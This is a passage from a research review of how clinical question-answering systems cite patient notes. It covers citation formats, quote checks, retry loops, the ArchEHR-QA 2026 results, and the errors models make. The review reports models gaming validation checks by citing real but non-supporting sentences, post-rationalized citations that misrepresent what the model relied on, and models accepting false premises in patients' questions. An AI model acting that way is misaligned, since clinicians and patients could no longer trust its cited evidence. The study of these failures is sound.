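A short answer to the bile-duct question might read: "Doctors placed a stent to drain her bile duct. Her liver tests kept rising, and a second ERCP found the stent blocked." The first sentence depends on note sentence 1, and the second on note sentences 5 and 6. The table cites the evidence for the second sentence in four ways. (It treats the paraphrases in the earlier table of this case as the note's own words.)

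| Form | Example | What a program can verify | What the reader has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline numbers | "... found the stent blocked (5, 6)." | The note has sentences 5 and 6 | Two sentences |
| Structured list | `{"answer_id": "2", "evidence_id": ["5", "6"]}` | The same, and that every answer sentence has an entry | Two sentences, if an interface displays the links |
| Quoted span with position | Sentence 6, characters 23–59: "sludge and stones blocking the stent" | These exact words are at that position | Six words, and a second span for the liver tests |
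| Note and header | Discharge summary, "Brief Hospital Course" | The note has a section with that name | The whole section |

Inline numbers need no special software, but a number shows only where the citation is, not how many of the preceding statements it covers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 synthetic questions from four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with instructions to follow each claim with a quote from the guideline. GPT-4.1 mini had cited 49.6% of its claims if each citation counted only for the claim directly before it, and 83.5% if it counted for up to three preceding claims. The model tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, five in a row in one example, so the reader would have to work out which quote belonged to which statement.

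Other models left citations out. Claude Haiku 4.5 would cite its main statement and then add an uncited sentence about how strong the evidence was, and GLM-4.7 Flash sometimes cited nothing at all. A program can easily find a sentence without a citation, but it also has to decide whether the sentence makes a claim that needs one. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to decide this.

A structured list makes omissions easier to spot because every answer sentence should have an entry. Jonker and colleagues instruct the model to return an empty list for a sentence without support, which distinguishes missing evidence from a forgotten citation. Majeedi and colleagues require at least one link per sentence. If no note sentence gives direct support, the model must choose the closest one and give it a confidence of 0.10 to 0.30. A later cutoff removes these weak links, which would otherwise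 look like ordinary citations.

The list uses two sets of numbers, one for the answer and one for the note, and a model can confuse them. Jonker and colleagues tried giving the two sets different letter prefixes to prevent this. A model can also return a number that doesn't exist. Irankhah and Fodeh's software deletes such numbers in the evidence selection step. That is reasonable for a list of evidence, but deleting a sentence's only citation would leave it without support, and no one would notice. It would be safer to treat the invalid number as an error.

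Neither form shows which evidence belongs to which part of a sentence. The example's second sentence makes two claims, but the numbers don't show that sentence 5 is about the liver tests and sentence 6 is about the stent. The simplest fix is to write one claim per sentence.

A quoted span can be attached to a single claim, and it gives the reader the least to read. Language models process text as tokens and are unreliable at counting characters, so it is better for the model to copy the words and for software to find their position. Discharge summaries often repeat a phrase, so the position is needed to show which occurrence is cited. The position becomes wrong if anyone edits the note or cleans up its spacing, so the system should store the version it used.

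References that give a note and section header, as in the EHRNote-ChatQA benchmark, are the least precise. One guideline section in Zhang and colleagues' collection has 5,405 characters, while Claude Opus 5's quotes average 176, so a reader with only that section's name would have about 30 times as much text to search.

A model can also cite a section heading. If the software that splits a note into sentences numbers the headings too, a citation to "Brief Hospital Course" is valid but provides no evidence for the claim. Marking headings as uncitable when numbering the note fixes this.

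### What a matching quote proves

Software can check a quote by searching for it in the source. Zhang and colleagues accept a quote if it matches the source, even if capitals, dashes or spacing differ. They also accept a quote with an ellipsis if the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order. Eleven of the 14 models attached a matching quote to more than 90% of their claims.

But a matching quote often didn't support the whole claim. The table shows five of the models. In the last column, claims also count as supported if a second search found the missing evidence in the guideline sections the model had read.

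| Model | Claims with a matching quote (%) | Claims the quotes fully support (%) | Claims supported after the second search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

All of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotes passed the matching check, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims (41.2% on average over three runs). Usually the claim contained a detail that the quote left out. For example, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote included only the dose and the purpose, not the week. The second search raised the figure to 85.1%, so in most of these cases the evidence was in the text the model had read, but the quote was too short.

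Long sentences explain part of the problem. The quotes fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's cited claims when the sentence had fewer than 25 words, but only 28.1% when it had 35 or more. GPT-5.4 did better at both lengths (81.0% and 72.1%). Telling the models that quotes must support every point of a claim improved results for most of them.

A language model judged whether the quotes supported the claims. It agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases, though both annotators had also co-written the paper. The test also favoured the models, because Zhang and colleagues generated each question from a guideline section that contained the answer. Patient notes often don't contain the answer, and a model may then attach a quote that is on the same topic but doesn't support the claim.

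Exact matching can also accept a quote that reverses the meaning of its source, which matters more in patient notes than in guidelines. For example, the quote "evidence of pneumonia" would pass the check because those words occur in the sentence "There was no evidence of pneumonia". An ellipsis can also reverse the meaning by leaving out a "not". Displaying the whole sentence with the quoted words highlighted would prevent this, though users would have a little more to read.

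### Validation and retry loops

A program can run the checks above before anyone sees the answer and, if one fails, return the answer to the model for correction. Arvan and colleagues do this when an answer is too long. Their retry loop also checks the consistency of the citations and the output format, and allows up to five attempts per case.

In ten experiments on the 47 test cases, 64.3% of the 470 outputs met all the constraints at the first attempt.

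| Attempts | Development outputs that comply (%) | Test outputs that comply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 96.1 | 86.2 |
| 4 | 98.1 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Final | 100 | 100 |

Arvan and colleagues report that all outputs complied within five attempts, but their breakdown reaches 100% only in the final row. Perhaps they didn't count the first output as one of the five attempts.

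The first correction attempt fixed only about a quarter of the faulty outputs in the test cases, even though the model received its own answer and the specific error. The correction loop averaged about 1.9 model calls per output, which is manageable, but the slowest cases needed five or more.

Of the 177 errors at the first attempt on the test cases, 94.9% concerned length and none concerned citations, which suggests that current models seldom cite a sentence number that doesn't exist. But the check can't detect a citation to a real sentence that doesn't support the claim. Claude Opus 5's quotes show that the gap between citing a real sentence and citing a supporting one can be large.

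A retry can turn a visible error into a hidden one. If the software reports that sentence 41 doesn't exist, the model can pass the check by citing any sentence that does, even one that doesn't support the claim. When shortening an answer, it can also merge two sentences and keep only one of their citations. A system should therefore repeat any evidence check after the last correction, and show an error message if it runs out of attempts.

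### Citing while writing or linking afterwards

A model can add citations as it writes, or a separate step can link the finished answer to the note. The first method needs only one model call, but later edits can separate the citations from the text they support. For example, Irankhah and Fodeh's rewriting step removes the citation numbers, so a hospital using their pipeline would have to link the rewritten answer to the note again.

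Adding citations after the answer is written links sources to the text the reader will see, and a different model can do it. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's comparison, a separate citation step improved citation F1 for all three models, mainly because they cited more sentences. The step can also reveal unsupported sentences if it is allowed to leave a sentence without a link. If it must cite something for every sentence, it will attach the closest match to an invented statement and make that statement look better supported.

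Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation added afterwards can't show how the model arrived at its answer, because the model wrote the answer before the search for evidence began. They add that citations produced during writing aren't guaranteed to show this either.

A system could use both methods and compare the results. If the writer cited sentence 3 and the linker chose sentence 6, the statement deserves a closer check.

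### The 2026 alignment results

Subtask 4 of the 2026 competition, evidence alignment, tested how well systems could link answers written by clinicians to the evidence for them. Fifteen teams entered. The table lists the systems with published descriptions, along with the teams ranked second and fourth.

| Team | Rank | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIT.UA-AAUBS | 1 | vote of three models | 88.0 | 75.9 | 81.5 |
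| WisPerMed | 2 | – | 86.9 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 3 | vote of several models, plus links from embeddings | 83.3 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| OptiMed | 4 | – | 80.7 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 5 | GPT-5.2, at least 3 of 5 runs | 83.6 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Neural1.5 | 7 | GPT-4.1, three stages, several runs | 84.3 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| HealthNLP_Retrievers | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one cautious prompt | 83.8 | 71.1 | 76.9 |
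| sebis | – | Qwen3.5-35B, all sentences together | 79.7 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| sebis | – | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, similarity cutoff | 52.4 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| sebis | – | Bio_ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 6.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Jonker and colleagues won with a vote across Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with worked examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with no examples and a strict instruction not to infer, scored 81.2, only 0.3 points lower, though that gap was enough to decide first place. The open model MedGemma 27B averaged 81.0 on the development cases, which is encouraging for hospitals that can't send notes to an outside service.

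Majeedi and colleagues built a more elaborate system, Neural1.5, with three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 links each answer sentence to the note sentences that directly support it and gives each link a confidence score.
2. It reviews the links, removes those that depend on inference, and adds any that are clearly missing.
3. It checks each remaining link with three questions: whether the answer sentence uses specific information from the note sentence, whether it would lose evidence if the note sentence were gone, and whether the connection is direct.

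The system repeats all three stages several times and keeps a link if at least half the runs include it and its average confidence is at least 0.9. This takes 15 to 25 model calls per case, but the system still scored 2.6 points lower than Jonker and colleagues' single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two systems use different models, so the stages may have improved GPT-4.1's score, but Majeedi and colleagues don't report a score without them. Most of the stages remove links, and the low recall suggests they removed too many.

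Arvan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times and counted how many runs included each link. Keeping links that appeared in at least three runs, rather than at least four, raised recall from 72.1% to 76.3% and lowered precision from 86.0% to 83.6%. F1 rose by 1.34 points. They say they compared the thresholds on the development cases, but the scores for the three-run threshold are identical to their test scores, so they were probably comparing test results.

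Three was a good threshold because an extra link, like an extra sentence in the evidence task, is worth keeping if its chance of being correct is above half the current F1, or about 40% here. On the development cases, links with exactly three votes were correct about 55% to 70% of the time, while links with one vote were correct only 15% to 20% of the time. The test figures are consistent with this, implying that about 57% of the links added by the lower threshold were correct. Outside a competition, a system could also use vote counts to mark links with few votes as uncertain.

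BIT.UA-AAUBS won because of its precision, with lower recall than five of the next seven teams. The full leaderboard therefore doesn't support Arvan and colleagues' conclusion that recall largely determined the ranking.

### Common alignment errors

In their prompt, Arvan and colleagues list four errors and give the model a corrected example of each. The illustrations below use the bile-duct case.

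- **Over-citing:** the system cites background as well as the sentence that states the fact. For example, it links "her liver tests kept rising" to sentence 5, which says so, and also to sentence 1, which describes the first ERCP.
- **Under-citing:** two claims come from the same note sentence, and the system links only one of them. Sentence 1 supports the first two sentences of the clinician's answer, so it needs two links.
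- **Citing a synthesized conclusion:** the system cites a sentence for an inference that no single sentence states. "ERCP was better for her than medicine" has no such source, although sentence 7 describes a successful procedure.
- **Citing structural text:** the system cites a section heading or a symptom checklist.

The third error has no perfect solution. A conclusion may follow from several sentences together, and an empty citation list would hide that evidence. Citing all the sentences is more informative, but the reader has to make the inference to check it. Labelling the statement as a conclusion would help.

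Missed links were more common than wrong ones in most of the systems. In one case, Jonker and colleagues' system found one of two supporting sentences but missed the other, which described warning symptoms in different words. For a patient with heart failure, Hosen and colleagues' system correctly linked the answer to sentences about procedures and outcomes but missed the diagnostic evidence, including that the heart was pumping out only 25% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. A reader following those links would not have found the best evidence for the diagnosis.

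The very low score for Bio_ClinicalBERT is probably not a fair test of fine-tuned classifiers, because Yurt and colleagues (the sebis team) trained it on development links that seem to have been faulty or different from those other teams used. Even their best system scored only 25.7 on the development cases, compared with 74.8 on the test, and they suggest that the two sets of cases differ. But Arvan and colleagues scored 86.0 on the same development cases, and Irankhah and Fodeh scored 88.8. Irankhah and Fodeh's recall figures fit a total of 138 correct links, while Yurt and colleagues' fit about 220.

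### Why linking scores higher than choosing evidence

The best F1 was 81.5 for linking answers to evidence and 63.7 for choosing evidence before seeing an answer. Jonker and colleagues scored 81.5 at linking and 58.8 at choosing, and the other four teams in the table of alignment results that used language models scored between 15 and 19 points higher at linking than at choosing.

Guessing doesn't explain this, because it scores lower in the linking task than in the evidence task. A development case has about 100 possible pairs of answer and note sentences, of which about seven are correct, so linking every pair would give an F1 of about 13. Returning every sentence in the evidence task gives an F1 of about 44.1 on the same cases.

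The main reason is that the finished answer determines which claims need evidence. In the evidence task, a system has to predict which facts a clinician would consider essential, and clinicians disagree about this. For the bile-duct question, one clinician might include the clotting problem that delayed the removal of the stones, and another might leave it out. Even a better model couldn't predict these choices perfectly. But once an answer says that the stent was blocked, there is little doubt that sentence 6 supports that claim.

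Clinicians also reuse words from the note, which makes the links easier to find. But similar wording isn't enough by itself. The embedding method scored only 59.5, and Irankhah and Fodeh's version scored 51.3 on the development cases. A good linker must also resolve pronouns and recognise paraphrases, so Irankhah and Fodeh include the whole answer in the prompt, though they report no score without it.

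The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tasks use different cases, and one counts pairs of sentences while the other counts single sentences.

### Correct citations the model did not rely on

A citation can point to a sentence that fully supports the answer even though the model never used that sentence. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited text supports the statement, and faithful if the text also had a causal effect on the statement. Citation faithfulness therefore differs from answer faithfulness, which means that the answer agrees with the record.

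Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin" and then cite a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. It could also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there. The researchers call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiments.

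In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer a question using five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. The passage it had originally cited was still there, so a model that cited by meaning would have been unlikely to change its citation.

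In one case, the model wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from that sentence to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. The citation changed for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences in three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages.

Such an experiment can easily mislead without a control. In one version, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they had chosen the passages this way, the citation rate without the added words was 100%. With the words, the model cited the passages in 79% to 90% of the new answers, which would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization if there were no control. The original study reported its rates without one, which Khan and Bhuyan criticise,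 so its figure of 57% may be too high.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. This is unsurprising, since the rewards didn't depend on the citations.

The researchers acknowledge that some of these citations could be reasonable, because the added words really are in the altered passage and a model told to use only the passages could fairly cite it. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the model ignored the original passage when it wrote the answer. It also tested only small models on general questions. Clinical notes could still be vulnerable because they repeat so much of the same wording. For example, a model could support a claim about a new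 blood clot by citing a line about an old one.

### Removing or replacing the evidence

A more direct test is to remove the cited text and check whether the answer changes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) used this approach outside medicine, on alerts about possible money laundering. The system scored 0.57 for faithfulness under evidence removal when it only retrieved evidence, and 0.76 when it also checked how its decision would change under different facts.

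The medical tests so far use questions that a model can partly answer from its training. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a removal test with six models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited in their explanations were necessary for the answer. Correct answers often depended less on the cited concepts than incorrect answers did, which makes sense if the models had learned the correct answers in training.

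*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a test that replaced retrieved medical evidence with irrelevant text. A model trained only to give correct answers lost 5.2 points of accuracy, so it had made little use of the evidence. A model trained to base its answers on the evidence fell 16.6 points, from 75.1% to 58.5%. Training can therefore make a model depend more on its sources, though this model still answered more than half of the questions correctly without relevant evidence.

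Models can also leave out information that did affect the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the explanations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the factors that changed their answers to medical exam questions. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answer, but the model's explanations rarely mentioned it. These models are old as of December 2026, and the study tested explanations rather than citations.

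For a reader checking a single answer, whether the cited sentence supports the claim matters more than whether the model used that sentence. If sentence 6 states that the stent was blocked, the claim is supported, however the model arrived at it. Whether the model used the sentence matters more for predicting how the system will do on the next patient. A model that answers from general knowledge will do well on typical patients, but will tend to fail when the answer depends on details in the note, such as an unusual dose or an unexpected complication.

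A model should rely less on its own knowledge when answering questions about a patient's record than when answering exam questions, because it can't know from general training that a particular patient's stent was blocked. It is more likely to use that knowledge for explanations, such as why a blocked stent makes liver tests rise, and then cite a sentence from the record that mentions both the blocked stent and the liver tests.

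Removal tests are also harder to interpret in notes. If researchers deleted sentence 6, a model might still infer the blockage from the rising liver tests and the stones found later, and so give the same answer even if it had relied on sentence 6 the first time. Researchers would need to remove all the sentences that support a claim, then compare the result with removing unrelated sentences and with running the model again without removing anything.

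Changing a fact in the note would be a more informative test. If a note gave a dose of 40 mg, researchers could change it to 20 mg wherever it appeared. A model that still answered 40 mg would not be relying on the note. None of the ArchEHR-QA teams discussed here reports a test of this kind. The closest is the third stage of Neural1.5, which prompts GPT-4.1 to consider what would happen if a note sentence were removed, but never removes the sentence and reruns the model.

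## How answers depart from the record

A system can cite the right sentences and still get the answer wrong, so researchers also examine the text of the answer. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns in intensive care, divides errors into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. These categories also suit question answering.

These categories describe the result, but to fix an error, a developer also needs to know its cause. The table below divides errors more finely and gives a likely cause for each. The causes are inferred from what models wrote, since nobody has traced these errors inside a model.

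| Error | How it shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reason | A "because" that the note doesn't contain | The note has two facts, and the model supplies the usual link between them |
| Reversed cause and effect | The facts are all in the note but in the wrong relation | The model squeezes several steps into one clause |
| False absence | "No mention of ..." when the note does mention it | The model overlooked a sentence, or the search never returned it |
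| Patient's words as record fact | Details from the message, usually without a citation | The message and the note are in the same prompt |
| Right citation, wrong text | The cited sentence is relevant but the statement beside it doesn't match | The model finds evidence by topic and paraphrases it loosely |
| General remark, loose citations | Advice that would fit almost any patient | The specific facts are hard to condense, and general advice is easy to write |
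| Omission | A missing procedure, drug or follow-up | Missed evidence, or the word limit |
| Answer where the record is silent | A definite reply based on nothing, or on a neighbouring topic | The model has learned to give an answer, and its examples all contain one |

One sentence can contain several of these errors. *CuraView* (2026), which checks discharge summaries against the patient's record, therefore labels each sentence with a set of error types. It ranks direct conflicts with documented facts as the most dangerous.

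### Four answers from Llama 4

Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed four answers by hand, all from Llama 4's answer-first run. The table compares the note sentences that Llama 4 cited with those cited in the clinician's answer. The F1 here treats the clinician's citations as correct, so it only approximates the official score, which uses the essential labels.

| Case | Llama 4 cites | Clinician cites | F1 | Main fault in the text |
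|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 1.00 | reversed cause and effect |
| Cirrhosis | 9, 13, 14, 15 | 7, 8, 9, 14, 15, 16 | 0.60 | omission |
| Sepsis | 2, 18, 21, 23, 24, 25, 26, 35 | 9, 18, 19, 23, 24, 26, 33, 34, 35, 36 | 0.56 | general remarks |
| Tuberculosis | 4, 6, 9, 10, 11, 24, 27, 28 | 2, 3, 21 | 0 | false absence |

In the pneumonia case, the family of an 88-year-old woman asked whether her antibiotics had been necessary. According to the clinician's answer, staff noticed her low oxygen and ordered a chest X-ray, which showed she was developing pneumonia. They then started intravenous antibiotics. Llama 4 correctly gave pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotics, but added "as shown by a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels". A chest X-ray doesn't measure oxygen, and the low oxygen was the reason for the X-ray.

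This answer had the best citation score of the run. Everything it mentions is in the note, and both of its citations are right. Its only error is in how it relates the facts, which the citation score doesn't measure. The mistake probably wouldn't have harmed this patient, because the conclusion was correct. A similar mistake could matter a great deal in another case, for example if an answer said that a patient's kidneys failed because doctors stopped a drug, when they had stopped it because her kidneys were failing.

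Soni and Demner-Fushman classify this error in different ways. Their case review marks the statement as refuted by the note, while the text of the paper calls it a detail the note doesn't support. Their conference poster, *A Dataset for Grounded Question Answering from Electronic Health Records*, calls it "unsupported attribution" and describes the reason as invented. Each label is defensible, but in a study that counts contradictions separately, the total would depend on which label the annotators chose.

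A clearer example of an invented reason comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records. One AI summary described a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". In the record, the doctor raised the dose of metformin because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. Worsening control is a common reason to raise a dose, so the error was plausible. It was also hard to spot, because a reader who checked the dose would find that it had gone up.

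In the tuberculosis case, a woman asked whether her husband was taking his tablets in the right order. Llama 4 answered, with five citations, that the note mentioned no specific order for the medications. But sentence 21 of the note contains a schedule for the steroid dexamethasone, which starts at 6 mg into a vein every six hours and falls in steps to a daily tablet before the drug is stopped.

The reply is partly defensible because the schedule sets the sequence of doses for one drug, while the wife was asking about the order of several tablets within a day, which the note may well not cover. The reply was still wrong because it treated the lack of that specific information as a general lack. A correct answer could have stated that the note gives no order for the tuberculosis tablets but does give a schedule for dexamethasone.

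Citations are poor support for a claim that something is absent from the record. One sentence is enough to prove that a patient received a drug, but "no order is mentioned" depends on every sentence in the note, so citing five of them proves almost nothing. False claims of absence are also common, at least in the related task of writing notes from transcripts of consultations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that GPT-4 wrote this way, and 56 of the 191 unsupported sentences wrongly negated a clinically relevant fact. Most of the 56 were in the plan for the patient's care, where they contradicted the conversation.

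The rest of the tuberculosis answer repeats the wife's account. She had written that her husband took one large tablet after breakfast, rifampicin two hours later and two more tablets after lunch. Llama 4 presented this as what the patient "is currently taking", without a citation, and guessed that the large tablet was isoniazid. The poster calls this error "prompt echoing over evidence". The wife had asked whether the schedule was right, and the answer repeated it with no evidence that the hospital had confirmed it. Wording such as "you wrote that he takes ..." would avoid the problem.

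Developers can also cause echoing by accident. When Jonker and colleagues had a model turn patients' messages into clinical questions, it kept misspellings such as "eatin" and "loosin weight". They had instructed it not to rephrase or correct spelling.

The family in the sepsis case asked about the chances of survival and the consequences after bowel surgery and a blood infection. Llama 4 wrote that staff would need to watch for possible complications such as infection, citing sentences 18, 21 and 23. The clinician cites 18 and 23 to say that bacteria had grown in the patient's blood cultures, so she would go home on antibiotics through a PICC line, a long catheter in a vein of the arm. Llama 4's citations are mostly right, but its answer describes an infection she already had as a possible complication.

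The answer also left out her healing wounds and her colostomy (an opening in the abdomen for stool), which she would have to learn to manage. Instead it included a remark that her diabetes, high blood pressure and high blood fats needed ongoing management. A checker would have trouble calling this false, because it is true of nearly everyone with those conditions. By the approximate measure in the table, the answer's citations score slightly above the run's overall F1 of 51.8.

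An answer can also cite the right sentence but change its meaning with a single word. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a model several times listed a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a chart-summary tool in live use changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". In both cases, the relevant sentence would be easy to find and cite.

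The cirrhosis answer left out the drainage procedure but contains no false statement. A reader can check every sentence of such an answer against its citation and find nothing wrong.

### Questions the record can't answer

Models often answer when they should say that the record doesn't contain the information. Akinrele and colleagues tested this with the deliberately unanswerable questions in *MedLoCoMo* (2026), the benchmark they also used to compare retrieval with reading the full history. Average accuracy on these questions was 14.8% with the full history and 33.5% with passages from an embedding search. Some of the failures with the full history are probably invalid replies from Mistral-7B rather than invented answers, but models still got about two thirds of the questions wrong with the retrieved passages.

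In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested larger models on 385 patient histories they had converted from MIMIC-IV data into dialogues. For 1,500 of their questions, the right response is that there isn't enough information. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model answered anyway.

| Input | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
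| Most recent visit only | 12 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Up to five retrieved visits | 23 | 29 | 8 | 21 |
| Full history | 30 | 30 | 9 | 25 |
| Table of structured data for each visit | 44 | 34 | 52 | 56 |

More text seems to give a model more material to build an answer from. A model that always declined would score zero, so the low rates in the first row are weak evidence of good performance. With only the latest visit, the same models found the right value for at most 16% of questions about laboratory results. The structured table gave the best results on laboratory values, at 89% to 92%, but also the most unjustified answers here. Perhaps models treat a tidy table as complete and take the nearest entry as the answer.

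Some of these figures may be wrong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received no record, it scored 0% for declining to answer, even though it answered almost none of the factual questions correctly. The scoring software probably didn't detect the way it declined. All four models were also well behind the best ones by December 2026.

A question can also contain a false premise, such as "Why did you stop my mother's antibiotics?" when nobody had stopped them. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum. In each case, a doctor had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They tested five models on 100 of these questions. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of its answers but went along with the question in 73%, so at least 61 of the 100 answers did both. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%.

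In one example, a woman with diabetes asked how to remove a splinter from a red, injured toe. GPT-5 generated a warning that such injuries can become infected quickly, followed by an explanation of how to proceed. In three of ten GPT-5 answers that physicians examined, the correction took up at most 5% of the text.

The researchers then gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question. GPT-5 still accepted them in 60% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%. Failing to notice false assumptions therefore explains only part of the problem, and telling a model to look for them won't be enough. GPT-5 also judged the answers, but its verdicts matched those of two physicians in 93% of the cases they checked.

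Sambara and colleagues supplied no patient records. A record could help, because a system could check whether doctors had stopped the antibiotics. It could also hurt, if the model cited a sentence about antibiotics and accepted the rest of the question as true. ArchEHR-QA can't show whether records help or hurt, because editing removed many of the false premises its posts might have contained.

### Errors the record already contains

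A faithful answer repeats any mistake in the note, as with the wrongly listed penicillin allergy described earlier. Copying is a major source of such mistakes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied daily progress notes from the intensive care unit of a US academic hospital. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of copied text in notes by resident doctors rose from 42% to 56%. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 of these notes against orders, test results and the log of drugs given. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

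About 61% of the errors were omissions, and 28% were incorrect descriptions of what had happened. One note, for example, recorded that staff were "holding" (withholding) quetiapine, an antipsychotic, while the patient was still receiving it. The other 11% were statements that had once been true. In one case, a doctor wrote that the patient's oxygen measurement had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. The sentence stayed in the note after the measurement fell again and the team restarted the drug.

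Copying may not have caused all of these errors. Only the outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). Discharge summaries, which ArchEHR-QA uses, may also correct some errors from the daily notes. Still, 86% of the errors were in the assessment and plan, where doctors explain what they are doing and why. A system answering a patient's "why" question would probably take its evidence from there.

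Medication lists have similar problems. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* compared what older patients on several drugs said they took with what their general practitioners and pharmacists reported. The three disagreed about 21.8% of 5,842 prescribed medications, and about at least one drug for 71.9% of patients. About a third of the disagreements were about the dose, and another third were about drugs that only the patient mentioned. In *Following the (e-)Medication List From Pre-Admission to After Discharge at Norwegian Hospitals*, a pharmacist explains that hospital doctors who lack information sometimes copy the list from the previous admission.

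A patient's message can be more current than the record, which complicates the advice to trust the note over the message. If a patient writes that she stopped a drug in March and a list from January includes it, she is probably right. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares patients' statements with the record and labels them as agreeing with it, contradicting it or filling a gap. The system gives less weight to a two-year-old medication list but full weight to allergy entries of any age. That is a sensible default for safety, though an allergy entry can be wrong from the start. The safest reply gives the date of the source and points out the conflict.

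There is little evidence on how models handle notes that disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues asked models whether a history contained a planted contradiction. In this test, 455 of the 495 histories did, so a program that always answered yes would score 91.9%, and no combination of model and input beat that. On a measure that gives equal weight to histories with and without a contradiction, models given the full history did better than that program (0.70 against 0.48), so they can detect contradictions to some extent when asked. Noticing a contradiction while answering a different question is harder. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites earlier work outside medicine in which leading models often ignored conflicts among their sources and gave overconfident answers.

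AI tools now write part of the record. *One note in three* (2026) examined three commercial AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations. One note recorded a heart tracing (ECG) as done when the doctor had only arranged for one. Another turned "yesterday" into a specific calendar date, and a third contained examination findings from a telephone call. A system that later answers questions from the record could cite any of these as evidence. Clinicians' notes aren't fully reliable either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The test may be too strict if every clinician fails it, but the result makes it hard to treat notes as the truth.

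In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III to measure how one such error affects later summaries. The model Qwen3.8-27B rephrased a passage in a note, then produced a second version that also mentioned an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, summarised the hospital stay from each version.

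The planted diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the original in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always still presented the diagnosis as a possibility rather than as confirmed, so they were faithful to the altered record, and the usual quality scores hardly changed.

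A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician judged that five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These numbers are small and the planted text is artificial, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably occurs in real records too.

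Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records. When these summaries made up half the text, rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. Having the AI reword copied notes made no difference, so the drop came from the summaries' content rather than their style.

### How often clinicians find errors

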